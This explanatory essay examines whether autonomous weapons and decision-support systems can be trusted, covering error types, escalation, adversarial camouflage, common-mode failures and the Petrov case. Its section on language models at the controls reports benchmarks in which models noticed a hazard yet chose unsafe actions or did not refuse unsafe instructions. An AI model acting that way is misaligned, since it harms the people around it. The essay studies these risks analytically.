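# Can Machines Be Trusted with Battlefield Decisions? Errors, Escalation and Proof of Reliability

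## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Navy has had simple ones since the 1980s to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a gun crew to respond. More are coming. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes preparations for a US command for autonomous warfare.

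These weapons act on incomplete information and without human moral judgement, so many people worry that one will attack the wrong target, or the right kind of target at a terrible moment. The other side might then respond, perhaps with automated systems of its own. Each response is a locally reasonable decision, meaning that it fits the information and rules available to the system at that moment, whatever its wider effects. Together, these decisions could lead to a large war that nobody chose.

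Debates about trusting machines with battlefield decisions tend to mix two questions. The first is about escalation, and asks whether a machine's error or narrow judgement can start a large war. The second is whether anyone can know a weapon's error rate well enough to allow its use.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how error rates and escalation are connected. Suppose a country's autonomous weapons make 100,000 decisions a year about whether to fire, one decision in 10,000 is a wrong attack, and one wrong attack in 1,000 leads to war. The weapons would then make ten wrong attacks a year and cause about one war a century. If the same weapons were moved to a tense border, where one wrong attack in ten leads to war, they would cause about one war a year with the same accuracy. Deciding what error rate is tolerable therefore requires some view of how likely a wrong attack is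 to escalate. The calculation also treats every wrong attack as a separate event, but weapons that share software can share a fault and fail together (a common-mode failure), and fifty wrong attacks in an hour would look a lot like an offensive.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The official definitions differ less than the disputes about them suggest. The US definition, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it expressly includes operator-supervised weapons. Sari (2026) points out that an operator in this sense is always a person. The United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has spent years on its own description. Its *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without intervention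 by a human operator, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

That addition matters because somebody always sets the parameters. A weapon is autonomous if that person picks only the kind of target and leaves the választ of the specific target to the weapon. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) illustrates this with two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM is a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, so its user has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, search a wide area and dive into whatever radar it finds. Nobody intervenes in the flight of either one, but only the Harpy is autonomous, because it chooses its own target. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN group drew a similar distinction between a particular formation that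 the attackers have themselves identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. On the chair's account, the distinction depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its makers built it for.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on these policies at the Pentagon, doubt that a yes-or-no definition is much use. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and that people who use the same words picture anything from a cruise missile to the Terminator. They write that such a mismatch contributed to the public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" while the Pentagon spoke of "autonomous weapon systems". They are right that the label alone is a poor guide to danger, since a Harpy is as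 autonomous over open sea as it is over a city. But the yes-or-no definition does identify the cases in which no person has looked at the particular target, and the worry about escalation starts with those cases.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. It is not itself a weapon. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), militaries have used such software since the 1970s. Early systems used elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data and can identify tanks or aircraft in live sensor feeds. Horowitz and Kahn place this software after leaders' decision to start an operation and before the use of a particular weapon. A wrong suggestion at that stage does no damage until somebody accepts it. How well this protects against errors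 depends on how carefully people check the suggestions, and Wood and colleagues list the tendency to defer to automation among the common objections to these systems.

### Who can stop the shot

Human supervision can mean that a person must approve each attack, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". For example, a computer ordinarily helps a fighter pilot identify a target, but only the pilot releases the missile. A weapon that needs approval for each attack is not autonomous under the definitions above.

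Supervision can also mean that the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is called having a human "on the loop". A ship's missile defence in automatic mode is the usual example. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for instance, finds and shoots at incoming missiles, and a sailor can switch it off.

Sometimes no human approves the attack or can stop it. A Harpy, for example, may be impossible to call back once it is in the air. Scharre compares this to a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home.

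These categories describe an arrangement on paper, and practice can be different. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, puts Phalanx in the "out of the loop" group, on the ground that a human's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's. Scharre makes the same point about a self-driving car in dense traffic at motorway speed, where a steering wheel in front of an inattentive passenger gives only "the illusion of control". Approval has a similar weakness, since it protects nobody if the operator sees too little to judge and presses the button anyway. The useful thing to ask about any of these arrangements is how many seconds the person has and what the person can see. (US policy, incidentally, does not demand a human in the loop, though officials often cite such a rule; Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, set out to correct them.)

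### Three failures at one checkpoint

"The weapon made a mistake" can mean at least three things, and arguments about autonomous weapons slide between them all the time.

Suppose that in the last days of a small war, an army has installed an automatic gun at a road checkpoint on a disputed border. The gun is set to fire on any vehicle that carries a mounted weapon and drives past a marked line. At dusk, a pickup truck comes down the road from the other side.

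Suppose the truck belongs to a farmer and the gun's software correctly labels it as civilian, but a fault in the firing circuit fires the gun anyway. This is a malfunction, because the system did not do what its makers built it to do. The cause may be a broken part, a coding error or an enemy who has broken into the software. It may also be a circumstance no tester thought of. Scharre mentions eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line.

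Now suppose every part works as designed, but the farmer has an irrigation pipe propped on the truck bed. In the poor light, the software labels the pipe a machine gun, and the system fires. This wrong classification is a false positive, meaning the system labelled something a lawful target when it was not.

In the last version, the truck does carry a machine gun and does cross the line. The four soldiers in it have taken a wrong turn, two days before their government is due to sign a ceasefire. The automated gun identifies the truck correctly, applies its rule correctly and kills them. A sergeant at the post might have noticed that the truck was crawling along with its headlights on and nobody at its machine gun, and might have shouted before firing, though soldiers get this wrong too. No part of the machine failed, but the rule was unwise in that situation and the machine had no way to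 detect that.

Scharre gives an example of this from military service. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports that Scharre believes a robot in the same position, programmed to follow the rules of war, would have fired at a little girl. Scharre then asked the audience how anyone could build a machine that can tell a lawful act from a right one, or write the rules for it in advance.

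The distinction matters most for testing. Engineers can look for malfunctions with inspections and stress tests, and they can measure wrong classifications by running the software on thousands of images with known answers. Neither method catches the shot at the lost patrol, because that shot counts as correct under the answer key. A weapon could score perfectly on every test and still fire it. An error rate therefore means little until we know which wrong decisions it counts. Better sensors address mistakes like the irrigation pipe, but not the shot at the lost patrol.

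Much of the official vocabulary covers all three cases at once. The Pentagon's 2012 policy, which Scharre quotes, defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Scharre likewise calls any departure from the operator's intentions a failure. These broad terms suit a commander, who wants to avoid all three cases, much better than they suit a tester. The neighbouring army may not be able to tell which of the three has happened, because they look the same from across the border.

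### Where the claim comes from

The claim in its present form comes mainly from Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote the 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its first footnote cites a related 2014 analysis by John Borrie of the UN's disarmament research institute. Scharre sets aside law and ethics and assumes that the weapon works properly under most operating conditions, meaning most of the places, weather and enemy behaviour its makers designed it for. He then asks what happens when the weapon doesn't work properly.

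Much of the argument is about consequences. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control. But when a weapon that needs human approval starts to pick bad targets, its operator can refuse the next shot. An autonomous weapon can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and so can every other one with the same flaw. Thousands of people are very unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake.

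An autonomous drone on patrol could start a war. A Harpy cannot come back, so launching one already amounts to a decision to use force. But a government could send a drone that can return to base on patrol before any fighting has begun. If that drone is armed and autonomous, Scharre writes, the government has potentially delegated the decision to start hostilities. Scharre allows that countries may avoid such patrols in peacetime but finds them entirely plausible in a crisis, when a commander would rather not risk a pilot and expects the enemy to jam communications. As with the lost patrol, but with higher stakes, the drone might then attack a legitimate military target when nobody wanted an attack.

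The report also discusses the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost a tenth off a major US share index within minutes. The later term "flash war" adapts that name to describe a conflict that grows through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene. This idea is narrower than the 2016 argument, which requires only one autonomous weapon and a tense border. "Flash war" is the title of a part of Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*. The term also appears in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), where Scharre observes that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he still asked whether a flash war could happen.

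This gives a mechanism but not a probability. The report relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will eventually fail, however careful their designers are. That is consistent with one disaster in ten years or one in ten thousand. The theory is more relevant to the error-rate question, because Scharre adds that nobody can reliably predict the rate of such accidents in advance. If that holds for autonomous weapons, a government willing to accept a small risk could not know how large a risk it was accepting. Soon afterwards, Altmann and Sauer (2017) took up the escalation question in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, remarking that the effect of these weapons on global peace had so far received comparatively little systematic attention.

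### The main positions

Some people want a ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for a pre-emptive one, though by 2023 it was asking for a treaty that "prohibits and regulates" the weapons. Around 100 countries now back binding rules of some kind, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Others would allow the weapons subject to limits and testing. U.S. Department of Defense policy, for example, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for proof of performance under realistic conditions. Some expect machines to make fewer errors than soldiers do. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command as saying in 2005 that robots do not get hungry or afraid, do not forget their orders and will do a better job than humans.

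Johnson could be right about the average error rate, and Scharre could still be right about the danger. A weapon that makes half as many wrong attacks as a platoon saves lives in most weeks of most wars. The worry about escalation concerns the other weeks, when many copies fail together or one fires at the wrong patrol. Some supporters of a ban also object to a machine making the decision to kill at all, and no test result would change their minds.

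## How a weapon decides to fire and where errors enter

The checkpoint gun may need only a second or two to decide whether to fire on the pickup truck. In that time its software goes through six steps, each using only what the previous step passed on. Armed forces use similar lists for whole operations. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* gives the US Air Force's list as "find, fix, track, target, engage and assess".

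A weapon's sensors first convert light, heat or radar echoes into a grid of numbers, many times a second. Later steps cannot recover whatever the sensors fail to record. Fog, low sun or a broken cable can cause such a loss, and some things are beyond a sensor's abilities. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) notes that the laser rangefinders on self-driving cars cannot measure the depth of water, and that Waymo's cars have driven into flooded roads. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre, studies these cars as a stand-in for weapons because their makers must report crashes to the US government, while armies keep their failures secret.

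In the detection step, the grid of numbers goes in and a set of boxes comes out. Each box surrounds something that might be an object and carries a score between 0 and 1. A detector can miss the truck, or it can draw a box around a shadow. Cummings attributes half of the self-driving crashes in California in 2023 to possible phantom objects, where the car braked hard for nothing and another driver ran into the back of it. (Some of those would have happened anyway, since about 30% of crashes involving human drivers are also of this type.)

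During classification, the software compares the contents of each box with patterns it learned from labelled examples, then assigns the box a label with its own score, such as "pickup with mounted weapon, 0.91". The software misclassified the farmer's irrigation pipe as a machine gun at this step.

Tracking joins the boxes from successive images into one moving object with a path and a speed. It can confuse two vehicles that pass each other, or lose one behind a wall. It also gives the software several chances to label the object. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of harmless trucks in any one image. A rule that required the same label in three consecutive images would cut that rate to eight in a million if the errors were independent. But the mistake usually repeats, because the pipe and the dusk are the same in all three images.

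The software then checks the track, the label and the score against a firing threshold and a set of rules, using a map and perhaps a list of protected places, and returns a yes or no on whether to fire. This decision can be wrong because the threshold is too low, the map is out of date, or the rule is a bad one for the situation, as it was for the lost patrol.

In the last step, the weapon aims at the target's predicted position and fires. It may hit something else, or a target that was lawful at the moment of decision may no longer be lawful on impact. This change in status matters more for a missile that flies for four minutes than for a gun.

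Militaries are already testing much of this sequence on large aircraft. OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes a California test in which an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, located and targeted a digital threat by itself, then launched a missile under human supervision.

### Recognising a tank and recognising a surrender

A Rude Vulture article about Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* quotes Phil Root of DARPA, the US military's research agency, on why people are harder to detect than vehicles: "A tank looks like a tank, even when it's moving." A walking person looks different from a standing one, and different again when carrying a weapon. Tanks are also rigid and come in a limited number of types, so an army can label thousands of pictures of them with little disagreement.

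Surrender has no fixed appearance. A soldier with raised hands may be giving up or waving to a friend. Somebody lying still in a field may be wounded, asleep or taking aim. The law of war protects fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action, so a system can correctly identify someone as a soldier and still be wrong to attack. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know what happened in the last minute, who else is nearby and whether a rifle is within reach. A system has few labelled examples to learn from, and human labellers would disagree about some of them.

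*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) uses a scenario to describe how designers want an AI assistant to behave. A drone over a divided city reports wounded soldiers, and the assistant tells its operator that there is no valid target. The scenario does not measure how often an actual assistant would do this.

Hostile intent is harder still to identify, because an image doesn't show it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical autonomous border patrol that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire. A warning shot can produce the same flash and bang as an aimed shot that misses, and differ only in the shooter's purpose.

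Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, sorts such tasks by the kind of reasoning they need. Keeping a drone level takes skill, and staying inside a permitted area requires following rules. Drones do both reliably. When no rule fits, the operator needs knowledge and, under the heaviest uncertainty, expertise, and Cummings argues that no current drone has either. Cummings gives the example of a factory in Iraq that the United States bombed in 1991. A sign in English in front of the factory identified it as a baby milk plant, but the Americans reported that the sign was a ruse and that the plant made biological weapons. After three decades, people still disagree about whether it was a legitimate target, so nobody can supply the correct label that a classifier would need to learn from.

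### What the threshold does

Classifiers also make false negatives, in which they fail to identify a lawful target. Raising the firing threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. No threshold eliminates both unless the classifier's scores perfectly separate targets from everything else.

The right threshold for firing depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a commander considers a wrong attack nine times as bad as a missed target. The weapon should then fire only if the chance that the target is lawful exceeds nine in ten. In general, the chance must exceed W/(W + M), where W is the harm from a wrong attack and M is the harm from a miss. A ship under missile attack may lose its crew if its gun misses one missile, so its threshold should be low. The checkpoint gun on a quiet border should have a very high threshold, even if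 it runs the same software.

How often a flag is right also depends on what proportion of the people in view are combatants. Imagine a system that observes 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are combatants. It detects 95% of the combatants and correctly clears 98% of everybody else. It therefore flags 95 combatants and 198 other people (2% of 9,900), so about a third of its 293 flags are right.

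The system is right about 98% of the people it observes, yet most of the people it flags in the town are not combatants. Other people outnumber combatants there 99 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. On a front line where half of the 10,000 people are combatants, the same system would flag 4,750 combatants and 100 others, and 98% of its flags would be right. The town's commander can therefore learn very little from an accuracy figure measured on the front line.

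A higher threshold makes flags in the town more reliable, but the system misses more combatants. Suppose it now clears 99.8% of the others but detects only 70% of the combatants. It flags 70 combatants and about 20 other people, so 78% of its flags are right, and it misses 30 combatants. By the nine-to-one standard, it still should not fire on a flag alone. These percentages are illustrative, since armies seldom publish real ones.

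A confidence threshold of 0.9 is a safeguard only if about nine in ten of the things that score 0.9 really are targets. An experimental US Air Force targeting program fell far short of that in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was good at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in perfect conditions, but performed very badly after a seemingly small change to the angle of the sensor and the number of missiles. Air Force Times puts its accuracy in real conditions at roughly 25%, while its confidence was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. A stricter threshold gives little protection against wrong answers with high scores.

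### When conditions change

Simpson's program had a common weakness. Software that learns from examples picks up whatever regularities they contain, including accidental ones that may disappear in a new place or season. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this brittleness and stress that the change may seem irrelevant to a person. They add that testing can make it worse. A weapon trained on many climates may get worse at the tropical conditions it once handled if engineers keep adjusting it until it does well on European test ranges.

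*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector trained on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle. The detector was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops when a detector misses or misnames objects, raises false alarms or places boxes badly. It scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or special coatings. Most of these vehicles were close to the camera and in plain view, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, so a weapon that confused them could fire on an ally.

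The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, and the score rose to 69.9. Even crude black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. So engineers can reverse part of the drop in score, though less than half of it here, and only for changes they anticipate.

Detectors that have not been trained on military images do much worse. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle", yet the best reached an average precision of about 30%. For small objects filmed from the air, none got above 10% on a stricter version of the measure. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because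 a box that left out a tank's barrel could count as a miss, and the same detectors did far better on people who filled more of the frame. The results don't show how well a well-funded army's secret systems perform, but they do show that a drone maker cannot download a detector and expect it to work on a battlefield.

False alarms can rise along with misses. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested a detector that looks for drones in heat images, with a threshold of only 0.25. It missed more than half of its targets even on the kind of footage it had trained on. On one collection of images, 3% of its detections were false when it had trained on that collection, compared with 76% when it had trained on another.

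### Missing data and deliberate deception

Sometimes the information a weapon needs never arrives. In *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, a paper for the US Navy's weapons-safety office, Nagy (2021) lists broken communication links, faulty sensors and typing errors as ordinary causes. Nagy argues that developers should deliberately include such gaps in the training data and measure how many they include.

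In a well-documented case from San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car detected her, braked and struck her, and she fell underneath it, where it had no sensors. According to Cummings, its software kept no record that she had been there a moment earlier. The car dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Missing data explains only part of this. Cummings adds that the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead, yet sped up as it approached the predicted point, and that its accelerometers registered the impact. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have guessed where she was. The missing information can also be a database entry, as in the case of the school described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

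An enemy can also deliberately supply bad data. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from *Four Battlegrounds* about US Marines who tried to reach and touch a DARPA robot designed to detect people, without being detected. According to Business Insider, two of the eight somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled under a cardboard box and another walked behind some fir branches. A human sentry would have spotted the box, but the robot detected none of the Marines because they didn't look like the walking people it had learned to recognise.

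*VFACamou* (2026) describes a more technical method, camouflage that reduces detection by drones while looking natural to people, so a human observer has no reason to suspect a trick. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, remark that until recently hardly anyone took seriously the idea that an enemy might exploit such flaws in autonomous weapons.

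The Marines produced false negatives, which are mainly a problem for whoever relies on the robot. False positives matter more for escalation. Somebody who wanted a border incident could try to make a harmless vehicle resemble a target so that the other side's weapon fires on it, or hide the people around a real target from the weapon. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gave the example of a reconnaissance drone that rates an area as almost free of civilians because of false data. Soldiers acting on that rating would have no reason to doubt it and perhaps no time to check.

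All these cases fit the argument in *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) that an autonomous system performs as intended only if its incoming data are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Data in war often fail to meet those conditions. Holland Michel concludes that such systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate.

Soldiers can prepare for errors that testing has revealed. If they know that a camera confuses trees with people, they can watch for that. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people. If that error never came up in testing, nobody would suspect it until after the shooting.

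In UNIDIR's announcement (2021), Holland Michel calls autonomous systems "unique" in having failures of this sort. That goes too far, because the F-22s whose computers shut down at the date line had pilots. The word "inevitable" also doesn't indicate how often such failures happen. But the argument does explain why a list of known faults, however long, cannot establish that a weapon is safe.

### Language models at the controls

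Most AI in today's weapons still follows rules that people wrote, according to Cummings, but companies want to add general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A, has announced a partnership with OpenAI to detect and respond to airborne threats. Cummings wants governments to prohibit these models from controlling weapons until someone can predict when they will make things up. Some of the supporting evidence is outdated, such as a finding that GPT-4 planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts.

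Newer models are improving quickly at physical tasks, from a low base. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine models on real robot arms and found that performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, although the models were still too imprecise and slow for practical use. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models completed none of 25 realistic tasks in simulation, and the best completed 32% of an easier set.

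An argument based on clumsiness may therefore not hold for long. The safety problems are more worrying because better performance does not seem to fix them. *SayDo* (2026) gave six leading models eleven household and laboratory tasks that contained a hidden hazard. The models chose an unsafe action 14% of the time in a chat and 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, and the benchmark's evidence indicates that they had noticed the hazard. *Inspect Robots* (2026) found that skill improved greatly between model generations, yet for three of its four unsafe instructions, no model refused more than 5% of the time. Specialised robot software has a similar gap between skill and safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites programs that succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but were unsafe in 18–28% of attempts.

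None of these experiments required a model to fire a weapon, and a test involving a toaster is a poor substitute for one involving a border. Still, the results show that a model can identify what is in front of it and do the wrong thing, as the checkpoint gun did with the lost patrol. A test of target recognition would treat identifying a target and acting correctly as one ability.

### One fault in a thousand weapons

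Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous weapons, and each has a 0.1% chance of making a wrong attack on a given day. If the errors are independent, the army will average one wrong attack a day. Some days will have none and some will have two or three. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 weapons share one fault, and that the conditions that trigger it occur everywhere on one day in a thousand. Each weapon makes one wrong attack that day and none on any other day. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but the worst day now has a thousand instead of a handful. This is called a common-mode failure, and it can't be detected from an average error rate.

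Real fleets fall between these extremes. Waymo had to recall all of its self-driving vehicles because they kept illegally driving around stopped school buses. Every car had the fault but showed it only when it met a stopped school bus, so the errors were spread over time. Weapons along a front could all meet the condition that sets off a shared fault at the same time, for example on the first morning of snow or when the enemy issues new camouflage. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side because of a software error, a hack or an enemy who has learned how to manipulate them.

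The harm then depends on how fast the weapons fire and how long people take to stop them. Noema reports that the US Air Force hopes AI will eventually let it hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that speed, if a shared fault made one attack in ten wrong and officers took six minutes to notice and halt the attacks, the weapons would have made 100 attacks, ten of them wrong.

Shared faults are also easy to miss. In the example, the army with independent errors would see a wrong attack on about 63% of days and would soon know it had a problem, while the army with the shared fault would have a roughly 70% chance of going a whole year without one.

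## What human moral judgement adds, and whether a machine needs it

People who want humans to stay in charge of weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, although he did not control any weapons. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that monitored the country's new early-warning satellites. A siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer system had registered a US missile launch and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". It then registered four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was not sure he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

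Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alert. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that it seemed suspiciously strong and clear. He said a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could pass them all under the circumstances. Radar operators told him they had seen nothing. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that the satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch, that Petrov thought an attack out of the blue unlikely, and that the system was new and its reliability still in question. Petrov also expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles.

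Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight towards the satellite because the sun, the base and the satellite happened to line up. As more clouds reflected the light, the computer counted more launches.

### Moral judgement, technical suspicion or luck

Most of Petrov's reasons were technical, and a computer could have used them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 10,000 and that the new system raised a false alarm one night in 100. False alarms would outnumber real ones by 100 to one. Suppose also that half of all false alarms showed only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 50 would start that way. The chance that five reported missiles were real would then fall to about one in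 2,500. The Soviet software's "highest" rating apparently described how much the signal looked like a missile, and did not account for what Petrov knew about wars and the software.

The lack of radar sightings was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden and colleagues say that the ground radars might give 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so in a real attack the radar operators would also have seen nothing for the first quarter of an hour.

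But thirty years later, Petrov put the odds at 50-50, not one in 2,500. If that was his view at the time, he could not decide what to report from probability alone and had to consider the consequences of each mistake. Confirming a false alarm could have pushed the leadership towards nuclear war, while dismissing a real one would have deprived it of some minutes of warning. Setting a weapon's firing threshold requires the same moral comparison of harms. A machine can apply the threshold, but somebody has to choose it, and the Soviet designers had apparently not allowed for a signal that was clear but wrong.

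Engineers eventually built some of Petrov's doubt into the system. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the next year, and later changes to hardware and software filtered out such reflections. So a machine can be built with this kind of doubt, but the Soviet system got it only after the false alarm. Petrov had it that night because he could question the system as a whole. A designer could in principle write a rule to distrust the system during its first year, though a designer who believed in that rule might not have put the system into service.

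Luck also played some part. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought a colleague trained only to obey would have raised the alarm. We know about this case because he was right. An officer who dismisses alarms on instinct will be wrong if a real attack ever comes, and one success tells us little about how often human instinct works.

How much depended on Petrov is disputed. The BBC reports that he kept the warning from his superiors, whereas Podvig finds that the alarm probably went up the whole chain automatically and that others would have recognised it as false. Even if they hadn't, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to be transmitted but doesn't launch anything. The Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its soil. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear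 Armageddon*, quotes Podvig as saying "nobody would've pressed the button". In 1978, a commander ran a simulated Chinese attack on a live computer without telling anyone, and the early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

If Podvig is right, Petrov did not save the world by himself. The case for human judgement would still hold, because several layers of people above him could also doubt the alarm. The case for good rules would be stronger, because waiting for an explosion requires no moral insight and a machine could follow that rule as well as a general could.

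Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, retells the story of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The submarine had been out of contact for two days when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The temperature on board had reached 45 degrees, and the crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The officers had authority to use nuclear torpedoes, but Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused consent because he did not think the submarine was under attack. Preventing the launch required both his judgement and the Soviet protocol that made his refusal decisive. Leys nevertheless argues that autonomous weapons could reduce unintended escalation if governments gave them the right rules.

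### Holding fire when the law allows it

Petrov and Arkhipov had to work out whether an attack was happening. Soldiers sometimes hold fire even when they know exactly what they are looking at and the law would let them shoot.

Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill"?* recounts Scharre's story about moral judgement in war. A farmer spotted his sniper team on a mountain at the Afghan border, and the soldiers expected an attack. Instead, a girl of five or six came with some goats, walked slowly around them and, they later realised, reported their position by radio. Scharre believes that scouting for the enemy made her a lawful target, yet nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

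An engineer might answer that the law permits attacks on such people but never requires them, so a weapon could have a rule against firing at children. That would work in this case if the weapon could recognise a child, but the next case might involve a confused old man or a soldier carrying a wounded friend. Human discretion includes making exceptions that nobody has written down. A very broad rule, such as never firing at a person, would remove many of the hard cases, but also much of the weapon's military use.

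Mercy may be more common than battlefield rules suggest. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues for autonomous weapons, cites an American study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Another study found that half of the F-86 pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns. Historians have since questioned the first of these figures, and fear as well as kindness explains some of the failure to fire. But if even some of it came from reluctance to kill, that reluctance has considerably limited the violence of war. A test of an autonomous weapon would count each decision to spare someone as a missed target.

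### Legal tests that require weighing

The law of war also requires value judgements. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army colonel's study of these weapons, Bell (2025) explains that the traditional legal test for such decisions is what a "reasonable commander" would have done, and that this test is harder to apply when an algorithm decides.

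Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose an army wants to destroy a bridge and expects the attack to kill four civilians. A commander might reasonably go ahead if enemy tanks will cross the bridge tonight, but the same attack gains very little if the two governments will sign a ceasefire tomorrow. A camera over the bridge will show the same four people in both cases. The commander could give the software a limit in advance, such as two civilian deaths, but the right limit may change while the weapon is in the air.

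This is a good argument against a weapon that must work out proportionality by itself. It is weaker against a missile-defence gun over open sea, where no civilians are in range and there is almost nothing to weigh. Human commanders don't have a formula either. Two reasonable officers could disagree about the bridge, so a machine whose decision differed from one officer's wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

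The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in a 2012 paper on banning autonomous weapons that the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants, on proportionality and on military necessity already implicitly require human judgement. He compared this requirement to the right to due process, and concluded that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force. On this view, a court that sentenced people by lottery would be wrong even if the lottery produced the same sentences as a judge. The comparison is easier to accept for a planned strike on a named person than for a firefight, where soldiers may have half a second to decide and cannot hold a hearing.

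### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, try to explain the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules. Deciding what a principle requires in a new situation takes sensitivity and imagination, which they argue a machine that only computes cannot have.

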